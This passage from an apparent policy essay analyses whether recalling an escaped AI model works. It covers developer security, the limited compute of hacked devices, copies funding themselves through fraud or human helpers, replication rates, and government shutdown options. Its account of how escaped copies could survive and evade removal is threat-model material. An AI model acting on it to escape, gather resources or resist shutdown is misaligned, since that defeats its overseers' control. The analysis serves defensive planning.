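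The objection also overlooks that a model's ability to escape depends partly on the developer's security. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. A developer that guards its weights better can raise the level of skill a model needs to be likely to escape, so that a recall works against some dangerous models that would otherwise have got out.

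This reply is strong for most of the misaligned models found so far. It is weaker for future models, because it holds only if security improves at least as fast as the models do. In the year covered by Palisade's comparison, the success rate of Anthropic's models against the same weakly defended targets rose from about 5% to 81%. Real networks are harder targets, but nobody has shown that their defences improved nearly as much in that year.

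### Less computing power outside the data centre

A second reply is that an escaped copy has only the computing power it can find, while the developer may have a huge fleet of chips. Anthropic's work on television boxes gives an idea of the difference. The Chinese news report describes a real network called Kimwolf, made up of more than two million hacked devices, mostly cheap boxes and routers. The researchers estimate that a network of two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but that together these copies would have only the computing power of about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. A developer with 100,000 H100s, a figure invented for illustration, would have 2,500 times as much.

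The comparison is even less favourable to an escaped frontier model, because it would be too large to run on these devices. It would need data-centre machines, whose owners can inspect and disconnect them. There are also far fewer data centres than homes with a television box.

A related reply is that shutting down the developer's fleet still removes most of the copies. If 100,000 copies are running and ten of them have escaped, a recall stops 99.99% of them. The escaped copies also lose any help they were getting from copies inside the company. The developer still has the same weights, so its researchers can study a secure copy to predict how the escaped ones will behave.

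Both replies depend on the harm needing a lot of computing power. They are strong for a hacking campaign that has to attack thousands of targets at once. They are much weaker if one copy is enough to cause the harm, or if the escaped model can obtain more computing power than it started with.

### A model with money or helpers

Suppose an escaped copy needs eight rented chips at $2 an hour each (both figures are invented). That comes to $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. If the copy earns less than that, it cannot cover its rent and has to rely on hacked machines. If it earns more, money no longer limits how long it can run. Once it earns $32 an hour, it can also pay for a second copy, which can then earn money too, so money hardly limits how fast the model spreads.

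METR's 2024 analysis estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one kind of fraud, in which criminals use email to trick businesses into sending them payments. At the invented price above, $200 million would rent chips for about 1,400 copies. That is only 1.4% of a fleet of 100,000 copies, so the reply about relative size still holds. But 1,400 copies of a very capable model, working day and night, might do as much damage as a large criminal organisation, so a recall that removed most of the copies could still leave most of the danger.

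Human helpers could weaken the replies further. Some might share the model's aims, some might work for pay, and some might think they were working for an ordinary employer. Identity checks stopped many of the models in *RepliBench*, but a person with real documents could pass them. A company or government with its own data centre could provide more computing power than an escaped model could probably rent unnoticed. This would be much like theft of the weights, except that the thief might be serving the model's goals without realising it.

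Money and helpers also make the model easier to find. Payments leave records, banks can freeze accounts, and accomplices talk. If each of 50 helpers independently has a 5% chance of going to the police in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. A single informer might expose only one group of copies, but the authorities would then know to look for others.

The replies therefore hold up well against a model that has to survive on whatever machines it can break into, but they are much weaker against one that can support itself by earning money or recruiting followers. This difference grows with the time between the escape and the search. Nobody has seen an escaped model support itself in these ways, so it is hard to say how capable it would have to be. A developer that finds signs of an escape should assume that an early recall is more useful than a late one, even though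 some copies are already out of its reach, because the hosted copies may be helping the escaped ones establish themselves.

### What could act after a recall has failed

The first responses to an escaped model would probably be familiar. Cloud companies could close suspicious accounts, owners of hacked machines could wipe them and fix the security flaws, and police could trace payments. These measures can work without finding every copy at once. Suppose each copy tries to enter 50 machines before somebody removes it and succeeds with 1% of them. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, so the population halves each generation and dies out. If it succeeds with 4%, it leaves two successors and the population doubles each generation. Fixing flaws lowers the success rate, and removing copies sooner reduces the number of attempts.

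Zhou and Freeman expect small replicators to double only every few days, which would give defenders some time. But they also think these replicators would be hard to remove because there is no central point to shut off. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic wants people to make systems harder to infect and prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

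In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends different responses for different kinds of incident. If people lose control of an AI by accident, automatic circuit-breakers should stop it. If the AI is working against them, the response should escalate in steps from containment towards neutralising the threat. For irreversible incidents, the only useful step is to restrict beforehand what an AI could attack. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend better protection for model weights.

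A government would first have to know whether an escaped model was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Officials who mistake an escaped model for a foreign government's hackers may retaliate against a country that is also a victim. If they instead blame a model for the hackers' work, they may shut down the wrong company's machines while the attack continues.

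An escaped frontier model would need data-centre hardware to run, so shutdown powers over data centres could stop it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not be enough, because an order to the developer would not stop a copy running on machines rented from someone else. Some AI governance researchers want a broader "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development and deployment whenever governments decide to. To use it against an escaped model, governments would need to know where the large collections of chips are and be able to order their operators to disconnect them.

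A power to order data centres to shut down machines would be most useful if it could be aimed at particular machines, because shutting down every data centre would also stop hospitals, banks and the defenders' own tools. It would also have to work across borders, since a model that could move its weights once might move them again to a country that refused to take part. It would have little effect on small models spread across household devices.

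In a 2025 study for RAND, Vermeer examined what could still be done if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. The study considers only measures that the United States could in theory take by itself, at short notice and with global reach, so it leaves out local ones such as disconnecting a single data centre. Its three options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. All three are uncertain to work and could do great damage themselves.

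The pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth, and it would damage electronics over a wide area. It could also disable power grids, water supplies and hospitals, and other nuclear states might take it for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet would slow the spread of copies and cut them off from one another, but each copy could keep running on its own machine, and the people trying to find them would lose their main way to communicate. The United States might not be able to shut down the whole internet, because many companies and countries run parts of it.

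An AI built to hunt the escaped model could in principle do less damage to everything else. It might delete the model's copies or occupy the computing power they needed. But it would have to spread through other people's computers much as the rogue AI had, and its makers would need to be confident that they could recall it afterwards.
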